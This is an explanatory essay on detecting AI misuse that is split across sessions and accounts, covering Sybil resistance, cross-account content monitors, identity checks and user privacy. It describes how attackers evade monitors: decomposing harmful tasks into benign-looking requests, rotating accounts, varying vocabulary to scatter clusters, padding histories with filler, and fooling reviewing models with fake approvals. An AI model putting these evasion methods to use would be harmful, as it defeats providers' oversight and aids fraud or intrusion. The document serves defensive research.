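# Linking Accounts to Detect AI Misuse: Sybil Resistance, Identity Checks and User Privacy

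## Why misuse detection depends on knowing which requests belong together

Misuse detection means finding people who use an AI model for purposes its provider forbids, such as fraud, hacking or weapons development. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also run monitors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that score requests and answers for signs of misuse, then block them or pass them to human investigators.

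A monitor that looks at one conversation at a time works badly against someone who splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. This is called splitting, or decomposition. To catch it, a provider has to decide which requests belong together, and an obvious way is to find out who sent them. Banks already do something like this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish who a customer is. Such a check takes some privacy from every user, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and people who study the problem disagree about whether a provider needs it.

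### One task in four requests

Suppose a man wants to cheat the tenants of a block of flats out of their rent. He asks a chatbot to write a polite letter telling tenants that the landlord has changed banks. He then asks for a short program that fills in names and flat numbers from a spreadsheet, a Polish translation of the letter, and finally an explanation of how long a bank has to recall a payment sent to the wrong account. Letting agents make all of these requests in their normal work.

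If he sends the four requests in one conversation, a monitor receives them together. The question about recalling payments makes the letter look more suspicious, so a good monitor might raise its score. But an honest agent who really had changed banks might ask the same four questions in the same order, so even the full set could lead to a wrong accusation.

A session is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself), with its own context. Now let the man open a new session for each request, always under the same login. A stateless monitor, one that judges each request or session by itself, receives a letter, a program, a translation and a banking question, and has no reason to object to any of them. A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. It can still put the four side by side, because the provider has filed them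 all under one account, meaning the login or API key under which it records requests. (An API key is the code by which a customer's own software identifies itself to the provider.)

Finally, suppose he opens four accounts and sends one request from each. A stateful monitor that tracks each account separately now does no better than a stateless one. The provider can either compare the content of requests across all its accounts and hope that these four, among millions, stand out as parts of one scheme, or attempt account linkage, which means deciding that two or more accounts belong to the same actor (the person or organisation behind them). Both are forms of cross-session detection, which looks for misuse that is visible only when several sessions or accounts are considered together.

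Research on monitors has run into the same limit. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests stateful defences against attacks split across requests. It assumes the defender can follow a user through a "stable account/identifier", and acknowledges that attackers might evade this by rotating accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) instead assumes that the attacker can create new accounts at will, and presents a monitor that compares sessions from all users.

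### Cases from 2025

By then, attackers were already dividing their work among several accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware. The actor signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. OpenAI says its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" found the activity, but doesn't explain how that process linked the accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), published four months later, describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each kept to one kind of work, such as configuring a private network on Windows servers or converting browser extensions from Chrome to Safari. Much of this looked like ordinary software work, but many of the accounts were active in the same narrow windows of time.

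The most detailed public account of splitting is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to the report, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or testing passwords, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers' own software tracked the attack's progress and combined the sessions' results, so no single conversation contained the whole campaign.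 The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests, so splitting was only part of how they got past the model's training.

How Anthropic first noticed the attack is less clear than later retellings suggest. The company writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which suggests a signal that built up over time, but it does not specify whether this happened within one account or across several. Linking accounts certainly mattered afterwards, when investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. That is a fair description of the investigation, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the first alarm.

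The campaign's request volume also made it conspicuous. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic says the campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, a pace no human team could match. The man with the rent letters sends four requests, and neither their speed nor their number would give him away.

### Recognition, uniqueness and legal identity

Anthropic could ban the espionage accounts without knowing anyone's name, but it had to know which accounts they were. Arguments about identity checks often conflate three kinds of knowledge that a provider can have separately.

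Recognition means knowing that the same actor sent two requests. A barista can recognise a regular customer without knowing their name. If the provider could tell that the rent swindler's four accounts belonged to the same actor, it could review them together.

Uniqueness means knowing that an actor holds only one account. Election officials in many countries do something similar when they mark each voter's finger with ink, which stops people from voting twice without showing their names. If a rule like this had been working, the swindler could not have opened his second account, and a monitor that checks each account's history separately would have been enough.

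Legal identity is the name on a passport or a company register. It establishes the other two only if the provider compares names across accounts and the registered person is the one typing, and neither can be taken for granted. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a group of extortionists who stole API keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The name on that account would have led an investigator to a victim. In another case, a single account turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Checking the reseller's passport would not have shown Anthropic which customer wrote what. Such relays also mislead stateful monitors, because a monitor that treats the account as one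 person's history combines the requests of strangers.

AI companies routinely recognise an actor without knowing who it is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* team bans the accounts involved in misuse, and its page about how it works lists attribution as something it does "where the evidence allows". OpenAI banned the Korean-language group even though it could not independently establish who was behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour had in some cases revealed links between activities that had seemed unrelated.

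These bans lacked uniqueness. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic reports that the operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Supporters of identity checks can cite such cases to argue that a ban does little until the provider knows whom it has banned. Opponents can reply that an identity check would have had to see through those same new identities. Most of the dispute is about whether a provider can achieve recognition and uniqueness, with tolerable drawbacks, without requiring legal identity.

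### What a provider can observe

Providers already have a lot of information about their users. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also covers the prompts and files that users submit, network addresses, device identifiers, browser settings, dates and times of use, and anything a user supplies to prove identity or age. The policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, for instance through its API, which is covered by separate agreements.

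An actor who wants to look like several people can change most of this, though not all of it with equal ease.

| Signal | What the provider receives | What an actor can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | An address at sign-up | Use a new one each time, as the malware developer that OpenAI banned did |
| Phone number | A number, where the provider asks for one | Get another, at some cost or effort |
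| Payment | Card details and transaction history | Use virtual or stolen cards, both of which Anthropic has found on fraudulent accounts |
| Network address | An IP address with each request, and a rough location from it | Send traffic through a proxy, which substitutes another connection's address |
| Device | Operating system, browser, device identifiers | Use another machine or alter the settings |
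| Timing | Date and time of each request | Spread requests out, at the price of slower work |
| Content | Prompts, files and the model's answers | Change the wording freely, and the subject only as far as the task allows |

Combining the signals also helps, since an actor who changes some of them may forget others. A device fingerprint, for instance, combines browser, device and network features to help recognise a machine even when no single feature would.

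Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows both the uses and the limits of such signals. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and operated in sync. The content of the requests also helped expose the campaigns. A prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst looks benign on its own, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition on that scale is peculiar to distillation, however, and the rent swindler's four requests do not resemble each other.

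According to the same report, Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata, the technical information that travels with a request, without asking those users for a passport. Signals that a provider gathers only to recognise accounts can therefore reveal legal identity, which complicates the distinction between recognising an actor and naming one. Privacy arguments about linking accounts have to take account of this.

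### The Sybil attack

In computer science, a Sybil attack is one actor posing as many, and a system is Sybil-resistant if some property of it makes extra identities impossible, costly or detectable. The term goes back to John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which considered peer-to-peer systems, where many computers share work with no central operator. Such systems protect themselves by redundancy. For example, they store a file with several participants so that one dishonest participant cannot destroy it, but this protection fails if the several participants are really one.

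Douceur, who worked at Microsoft Research, asked whether a participant could tell from messages alone that two others were distinct. His model favors the defender, since messages always arrive and no participant can break standard cryptography. The model excludes direct links between participants, because a physical link would be a kind of centrally supplied identification. The only direct way for two participants to prove they are distinct is to perform a task that one participant could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. Douceur derives four results from this model.

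1. An attacker can pass as several participants in proportion to its resources. If it has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system admits, it can present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). A machine fifty times as powerful as the minimum counts as fifty.
2. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, the number has no limit. The attacker passes one test, frees its resources and uses them again for the next.
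3. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help once attackers are numerous or rich enough. Suppose that q vouchers suffice for admission. Then q attackers, or a smaller group with enough computing power to pose as q, can vouch for as many invented identities as they like.
4. Vouching also fails if honest participants do their testing at different times. With |C| honest participants, even the weakest attacker can obtain ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities, by presenting a different one to each group of q. With a hundred honest participants and ten vouchers required, that makes ten.

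A system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur held that no large system could meet these conditions. His alternative was a trusted agency that vouches that each participant has exactly one identity.

An AI provider is in a better position than Douceur's participants. It decides who may open an account and on what evidence, so it can act as a central authority. Douceur's result depends on there being no such authority, so the paper does not show that a provider must fail. The provider also receives content, network addresses and device data that Douceur's participants lack, and it can tolerate false accounts for a while and remove them later.

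A provider can issue accounts without knowing that each one belongs to a different person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice, most providers rely on another organization's authority. Douceur observed in 2002 that some systems identified computers by their network addresses, and so relied, without acknowledging it, on the body that allocates addresses. He warned that unrelated changes to such a mechanism could undo the security of a system that depends on it. AI providers rely in the same way on email companies, phone operators and card issuers, none of which set out to give each person exactly one address, number or card. When a card issuer lets customers create virtual card numbers, different card numbers become weaker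 evidence that two accounts have different owners.

Douceur's four results apply here only as rough analogies, because this setting falls outside his model. A subscription fee works like his resource test, and an actor with a hundred times an ordinary user's budget can pay it a hundred times. A check made only at sign-up resembles tests that are not simultaneous, because whatever was used to pass it may be reusable afterwards. Resellers and business customers vouch for their users, whom the provider admits on their word. How much these weaknesses matter depends on what an extra account costs and what it is worth to the person seeking it.

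### Five views and four questions

Proposals for dealing with split tasks fall into five groups. The first would monitor content across all accounts without trying to establish who users are. The second would verify users' identities, and the third would infer links between accounts from device, network and payment signals. The fourth would issue anonymous credentials, which are cryptographic proofs that their holder meets a condition without showing who the holder is, and use them to limit each person to one account. Under the fifth, providers would not link users' queries at all. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether content alone can show whose answers are being combined, how much a new identity costs an attacker, how much linked records reveal and to whom, and how many ordinary users a provider would wrongly flag or shut out.

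## The case for watching content across all accounts, without identity

The man with the rent letters can disguise his account data, but he has less control over the content of his requests, because he needs the same answers whichever account he uses. On this view, a provider should compare the content of requests from all accounts, looking for combinations that add up to something harmful, and stop trying to work out who sent each one.

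Comparing content across accounts spares people a passport check, and it can also help where an identity check doesn't. An identity check is no help with stolen accounts, which Anthropic's September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists among recent misuse, or with three accomplices who each open one account under their real names. Comparing content works the same way in all these cases. It also still works when someone switches accounts, because the provider can compare new requests with what the old account asked.

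Two research groups built monitors of this kind in 2026. Both ask what a provider can do when it can't trust account data, though neither argues against identity checks as such. Both also had to deal with scale, because no provider can afford to have a language model compare each new request with millions of earlier ones.

### A monitor that compares sessions as they arrive

Brown and colleagues (2026) first built the attack that their monitor is meant to catch. One model holds the whole hacking task and gives narrow pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering work, to separate sessions of a stronger model under different accounts. The first model solved none of ten hard hacking exercises alone, but it solved about 37% of them this way. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack at a modest false positive rate (the share of ordinary use that it wrongly flags) when the pieces arrived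 in a single conversation, but it caught only about a fifth when they arrived in separate accounts.

The new monitor handles each incoming request in five steps.

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a small language model, gives the request and the conversation so far a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects.
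3. The program compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, meaning a group of similar earlier sessions from any account, and assigns the request to the nearest. If even the nearest centre is too far away, the request starts a cluster of its own.
4. Each cluster keeps a store of suspicious entries. The program removes duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
5. A language model reviews the request beside the most suspicious entries in its cluster, and allows or refuses it. This happens only if the request itself scored fairly high or if the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion from other sessions.

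To decide whether to review a cluster, the program adds up its k highest scores and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score, so a single alarming session can't trigger a review. If k is three and the threshold is 1.2, three sessions that each score 0.45 add up to 1.35 and trigger a review, although none of them would have drawn attention on its own. The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. It receives session numbers so that it can tell the sessions apart, but no names.

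Routing by cluster reduces computation. With N earlier sessions and embeddings of length d, regrouping all the sessions for each request would take on the order of d × N² operations, and comparing the request with every earlier session would take d × N. Comparing it with M cluster centres takes about d × M, and M is much smaller than N. As a result, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than under the standard monitor.

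### What the comparison adds

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues scattered the sessions of 50 distributed attacks at random among harmless conversations from public records of agents, such as coding and web agents. They repeated this five times with fresh samples. The harmful requests came from security-competition hacking puzzles, which the researchers treated as forbidden for the test without suggesting that a real provider should refuse them. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

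| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

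The last two rows seem to me the most favourable to the new monitor. It reached the same recall (the share of real misuse caught) while refusing fewer than half as many innocent conversations. The 99th percentile of detection time, counting each missed campaign at its full length, also fell from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4.

The improvement over a standard monitor is still smaller than one would expect from the one-in-five figure, since the standard monitor caught 55% to 75% of campaigns in this larger test. Part of the reason may be the scoring, because a campaign of many requests gives even a weak monitor many chances to refuse one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. This is hard to see in the table because its rows use different false positive rates, but recall does fall for both monitors between the lighter and the heavier traffic at the less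 strict settings. A large provider presumably receives far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one.

The method also works only if the fragments resemble one another. Pieces of a hacking task tend to, because they involve the same files, tools and target. But the rent swindler's letter, spreadsheet program, translation and banking question would go to four different clusters, each full of honest requests of the same type, so no cluster would look suspicious.

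Six of the paper's authors red-teamed successive versions of the monitor for two months, attacking it to find its faults. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments as they worked. They produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs, and found two weaknesses. If an attack described its pieces in varying vocabulary, the pieces could be scattered among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous entries could also stay in a cluster's store for too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers made the monitor consult a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the nearest, and added the duplicate removal and suspicion ranking in step 4.

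The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which it had not been designed to do. People who develop a jailbreak, wording that gets a model past its refusals, usually try many variants, and in this exercise they kept reusing similar ones after switching user IDs. The monitor became more likely to refuse a request as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas extra length within a single conversation stopped making a difference after the first few thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It also caught 528 of 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to deceive the reviewing model itself, for instance with fake approvals. These results are good evidence that a new account does not give an attacker a fresh start. The researchers nonetheless write that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", because someone who disguises the pieces thoroughly enough can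 still complete part of a task.

### Grouping requests by purpose

The swindler's four requests share a purpose but almost no vocabulary. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the semantic gap in *TwinGate*. They assume the worst case for a provider, in which it has no trustworthy account, session or network data and receives only a single stream of text from all users. They train an embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful goal, even if their subjects differ.

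For training material they collected 8,681 harmful goals from four public safety benchmarks and had three language models split them. They kept a split only if the combined answers achieved the goal in full. Every fragment then received the same label as the other fragments of its goal and the goal itself. For a harmful fragment i, training minimises this quantity:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

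Here zᵢ is the fragment's embedding, and the product zᵢ·zₚ is larger the closer two embeddings lie. The sum over p covers P(i), the set of other requests in the training batch with the same label. The sum over j covers everything in the batch except i, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in closeness affect L. Minimizing L moves fragments of one goal towards each other and away from the rest. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes harmful fragments away from them but never pulls harmless requests together. When the researchers trained a version that also pulled harmless requests together, detection collapsed.

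Including the whole goal in the training data helps because it connects requests that otherwise have little in common. For example, a letter about new bank details and a program that fills in flat numbers both relate to "cheat tenants out of their rent". If training moves both towards that sentence, they end up near each other. The system performed substantially worse without the complete goals.

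A model trained this way tends to flag too many requests, so TwinGate adds a second encoder. This is an unmodified off-the-shelf embedding model, so it represents the literal meaning of a request. When a request arrives, the system first uses this encoder to look for a near-duplicate in the history. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict and stops, so that a popular harmless question isn't flagged just because it is asked often. Otherwise, the system compares the request with earlier ones by purpose and refuses it if even one is close enough.

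The first fragment of a scheme always gets through because it has nothing to match yet. In a test with one split per goal, the first refusal came on average at position 2.65, so an attacker got between one and two answers. Requiring two matching requests before a refusal lowered recall from 0.77 to 0.73, and requiring three lowered it to 0.51.

The full dataset has 3.62 million requests. Besides the harmful fragments, it contains 603,842 unconnected harmless requests and 250,625 harmless goals. The same three models split these goals too, so that TwinGate could not recognise an attack by its style. Sun and colleagues reserved a tenth of the goals for testing. On these, TwinGate recognised more than 76% of harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An earlier type of monitor, in which a language model reads a fixed window of recent requests, flagged over 10% of harmless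 requests. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate, and 18% when it had full access to TwinGate's internals.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Brown and colleagues, who count wrongly refused conversations, while Sun and colleagues count wrongly refused requests. A long conversation gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake, so the same system would look worse if measured by conversation. The harmless traffic was also unusually clean, because Sun and colleagues removed every request that its source dataset marked as unsafe or that an existing safety filter rejected. This probably removed many of the innocent people who are hardest to judge, such as security researchers and crime novelists. Other researchers have since tested TwinGate, and there is a proof that monitors of this type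 have limits.

TwinGate also doesn't establish that the same person sent both of the requests it matches. If somebody in Leeds asks the swindler's first question and a letting agent in Cardiff asks something close to his third, the agent may get a refusal because of a stranger's question. Neither system settles whether content can ever show whose answers somebody is combining.

Memory is a further constraint. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million past requests, and the system handled more than 1,700 requests a second, so the store covered roughly an hour of traffic. More hardware would extend this, but the researchers point out that storing everything indefinitely would also violate privacy principles. They instead merge similar old entries into one representative and discard the entries that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up well when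 the store had room for only a quarter of the requests, but became severely worse at a tenth.

### Clio and patterns in aggregate

Anthropic had been clustering real conversations well before either paper. Its tool Clio, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), was designed to show what people use Claude for without staff having to read their chats. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and a final model removes any description that still contains them. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final output.

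Anthropic tells users that in this kind of use Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour. But when Anthropic uses Clio to search for misuse, Tamkin and colleagues explain, it switches off both the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. There is a good reason for this, since a minimum group size would hide a ring of a dozen accounts. But Clio then lacks some of the protections that make it attractive as a privacy tool.

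Clio found misuse that no single conversation would have shown. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts had used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play. A third group of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Reviewers investigated the accounts before removing them, because Anthropic took no automatic action based on a cluster alone. All three cases involved large volumes of activity, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

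The privacy of the ordinary, aggregated output is also disputed. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic (2026) reports a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. When the results showed violations of its rules, the company passed the aggregate data to its Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed.

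In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of the tool on a mix of invented medical chats and real chats from a public dataset. They showed that an outsider could plant conversations that made the summaries reveal someone else's details. An outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and was almost never wrong when claiming to have found it. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described mitigations, but it considers planted conversations impractical in its threat model because an attacker would not know when the company was sampling or what question the researchers were asking, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may well know a study's design,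 and that malicious actors already send very large numbers of conversations.

They disagree partly about how easily one person can flood the system. A rule that hides any group with fewer than a set number of accounts protects people only if the accounts belong to different people. A Sybil attack therefore also threatens this approach's privacy protection, even though the approach is supposed to work without knowing who is who.

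### What providers do now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on content alone. Anthropic combines human review with classifiers, which are models that look for particular violations during a conversation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents another method Anthropic has used. A model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use, with references so that a reviewer can check the originals. Each report usually covers a single user. Sumers and colleagues contrast this with Clio, which gives a broad view across many users but little depth on any of them.

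Comparing sessions over time requires storing them, which has caused friction with business customers. Many had agreements that the provider would delete prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended such deletion for its most capable models in June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5, and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic explains that personal accounts saw no change because it was already keeping their conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company never gave a reason for choosing 30 days in particular.

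The September announcement offers a way round this. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's retention rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related interactions, after which OpenAI staff learn only the type and severity of the activity. According to its current developer documentation, OpenAI stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The documentation also allows OpenAI to require retention and human review of flagged content for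 particular customers, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

These designs show that a provider can look for patterns over time without its employees reading the text. Both companies mention misuse across accounts as a motive, but neither explains in its announcement whether the automated system compares one customer's stored requests with another's, as watching content across all accounts would require. If the system doesn't, it can catch a scheme inside one organisation but will miss one that an actor divides among several.

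### What users give up

This approach doesn't require anyone to send a passport scan or a photograph of their face. People without documents can use the service, and so can people who would be in danger if their names were attached to their questions. The provider doesn't create a new store of identity documents that could be stolen. Software does almost all of the comparing, and in a design like that of Brown and colleagues, even the reviewing language model reads only a small share of requests.

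The drawback is that an automated system reads everyone's requests, stores them for some time and compares them with those of strangers. This applies to a person asking about a miscarriage as much as to a swindler, and for many people the content of their chats is far more sensitive than the name on their passport. The requests aren't anonymous just because there is no identity check, since people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives, and paste in letters that include their address. Storing only embeddings would reduce the exposure somewhat, but the monitor that Brown and colleagues built has to keep the text of suspicious entries so that a model can read them later. Once a provider acts on a cluster, it usually wants to ban the accounts behind it, and it can then consult whatever else it knows about them.

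The customers who objected to retention were mostly organisations with lawyers, regulators and bargaining power, and both companies built their alternatives for those organisations. People with personal accounts can use neither alternative, though their conversations are just as useful to this kind of monitor.

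## The case for verifying who users are

If each person had exactly one account, the rent swindler's four requests would all come from the same account. A provider that kept a record of each account's suspicious requests would then have all four together, without searching for them among millions. People who favour identity checks argue that asking users to prove who they are is the most direct way to limit each person to one account, since a second passport is much harder to get than a second email address.

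Experimental evidence suggests that keeping a memory for each account helps to catch tasks split across several requests. There is much less evidence that identity checks would make accounts match people, and it comes mainly from the experience of banks.

### A memory of thirty requests

For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues collected 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and that a small open model can't answer alone. The small model then broke each question into harmless-looking sub-questions, asked a stronger model those, and used the replies to work out an answer. When asked the original questions directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised the share answered correctly to between 45% and 51%.

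A monitor that read the sub-questions one at a time had trouble telling them from innocent ones. Llama Guard, a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60 on the sub-questions. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After further training on examples of this attack, Llama Guard reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks.

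The researchers then judged users instead of individual requests. The tuned guard model scores everything a user sends, and the program keeps that user's 30 most suspicious requests in a buffer. When a new request comes in, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious entry, and labels the user harmful or benign. The system refuses all later requests from users labeled harmful. The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests, varying how many of an attacker's requests were harmful.

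With Llama-3-70B as the reader, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, which halves the number of pairs the detector misranks. With the much smaller guard model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a model that can work out how thirty requests are related. Today's models are much better at this than Llama-3-70B, so a provider might now gain more from the same design.

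Attackers can weaken the buffer by adding harmless filler. A simpler monitor that reads only a user's latest requests fails completely if the attacker sends enough innocent questions to push the incriminating ones out of view. The buffer resists this better because it keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are. But filler still caused many more false alarms with every classifier the researchers tried. One likely reason is that longer histories contain more oddities, so even an honest user's strangest 30 requests out of 400 will tend to look worse than their strangest 30 out of 40.

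The buffer also raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of attackers, its precision (the share of flagged users who really were attackers) stayed between 13% and 19%, whether one in ten or one in 4,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful. Judging requests singly did about as well at one in ten, but its precision fell to almost nothing as harmful requests became rarer. The paper also reports a "false positive rate", but in every row that figure and the precision add up to exactly one, so it appears to be the share of flags that were mistaken, not the share of harmless users who were flagged.

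It is hard to say how this would carry over to a real service. The harmless requests in the test came from a public exam on hazardous knowledge, so innocent users were unusually easy to mistake for attackers, whereas most real users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. But attackers are much rarer among real users, which lowers precision.

### What the experiment takes for granted

The test depends on users keeping stable accounts, as Brown and colleagues assume. They give three responses to the worry that attackers will rotate accounts. Each new account takes some effort and perhaps another means of payment. Banks' customer checks limit how many payment identities a person can get, and a provider could use that limit. Rotation may also leave patterns that a provider can detect. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to get, for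 instance with stronger identity or payment checks, but they leave the design of such checks to others.

The experiment shows how much a linked history helps, but doesn't test whether a passport check would produce one. If an actor spreads *n* suspicious requests evenly over *a* accounts, each account's buffer holds *n/a* of them. Sixty requests from one account fill its buffer twice, but spreading them over sixty accounts leaves one in each buffer, so the monitor has to judge each request on its own. Identity checks are meant to keep *a* at one, or at least limit it to the number of people whose documents the actor can use. That number depends on how much a bought or stolen account costs.

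Some offenders never switch accounts. Brown and colleagues open with the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. If someone like him uses one account throughout, a memory for each account can work without his name. At the other extreme, a state-backed group can probably obtain identity documents. Identity checks should therefore matter most for the people in between, who would open a second email account but can't or won't use someone else's passport. The proposal depends heavily on how many attackers are like this, and I know of no good estimate.

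Supporters of verifying legal identity also argue that a ban on a person lasts longer than a ban on an email address, and that knowing who users are can count in their favour. A question about how a virus enters cells looks less suspicious if the provider knows that it comes from a university virologist. The access programmes for security and biology researchers depend on providers knowing who is asking.

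### What banks do with a name

The usual model for verifying users is banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe what US law requires of banks. When a customer opens an account, the bank must identify them and verify their details. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then assesses each customer's risk, examines the risky ones more closely, monitors accounts for as long as they stay open, and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury.

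These duties took a long time to have much effect. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but regulators did not enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports and evasion both rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers began to split their deposits across accounts and days to keep each one below $10,000. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in itself under US law. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set common standards, and its recommendations have since spread customer checks to much of the world. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. Even so, shell companies continued to hide criminals from FinCEN.

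Structuring is the closest precedent for splitting a task, but an AI provider would gain less than a bank does from knowing who its customers are. If a customer deposits $6,000 at each of two branches on the same day, a bank that knows it was the same customer can add up the deposits and see that they exceed the limit. Requests to a chatbot can't be added up this way. Somebody still has to judge what a letter about new bank details and a question about recalled payments mean together, and the precision figures above show how often that judgement is wrong even when the provider knows exactly whose requests they are.

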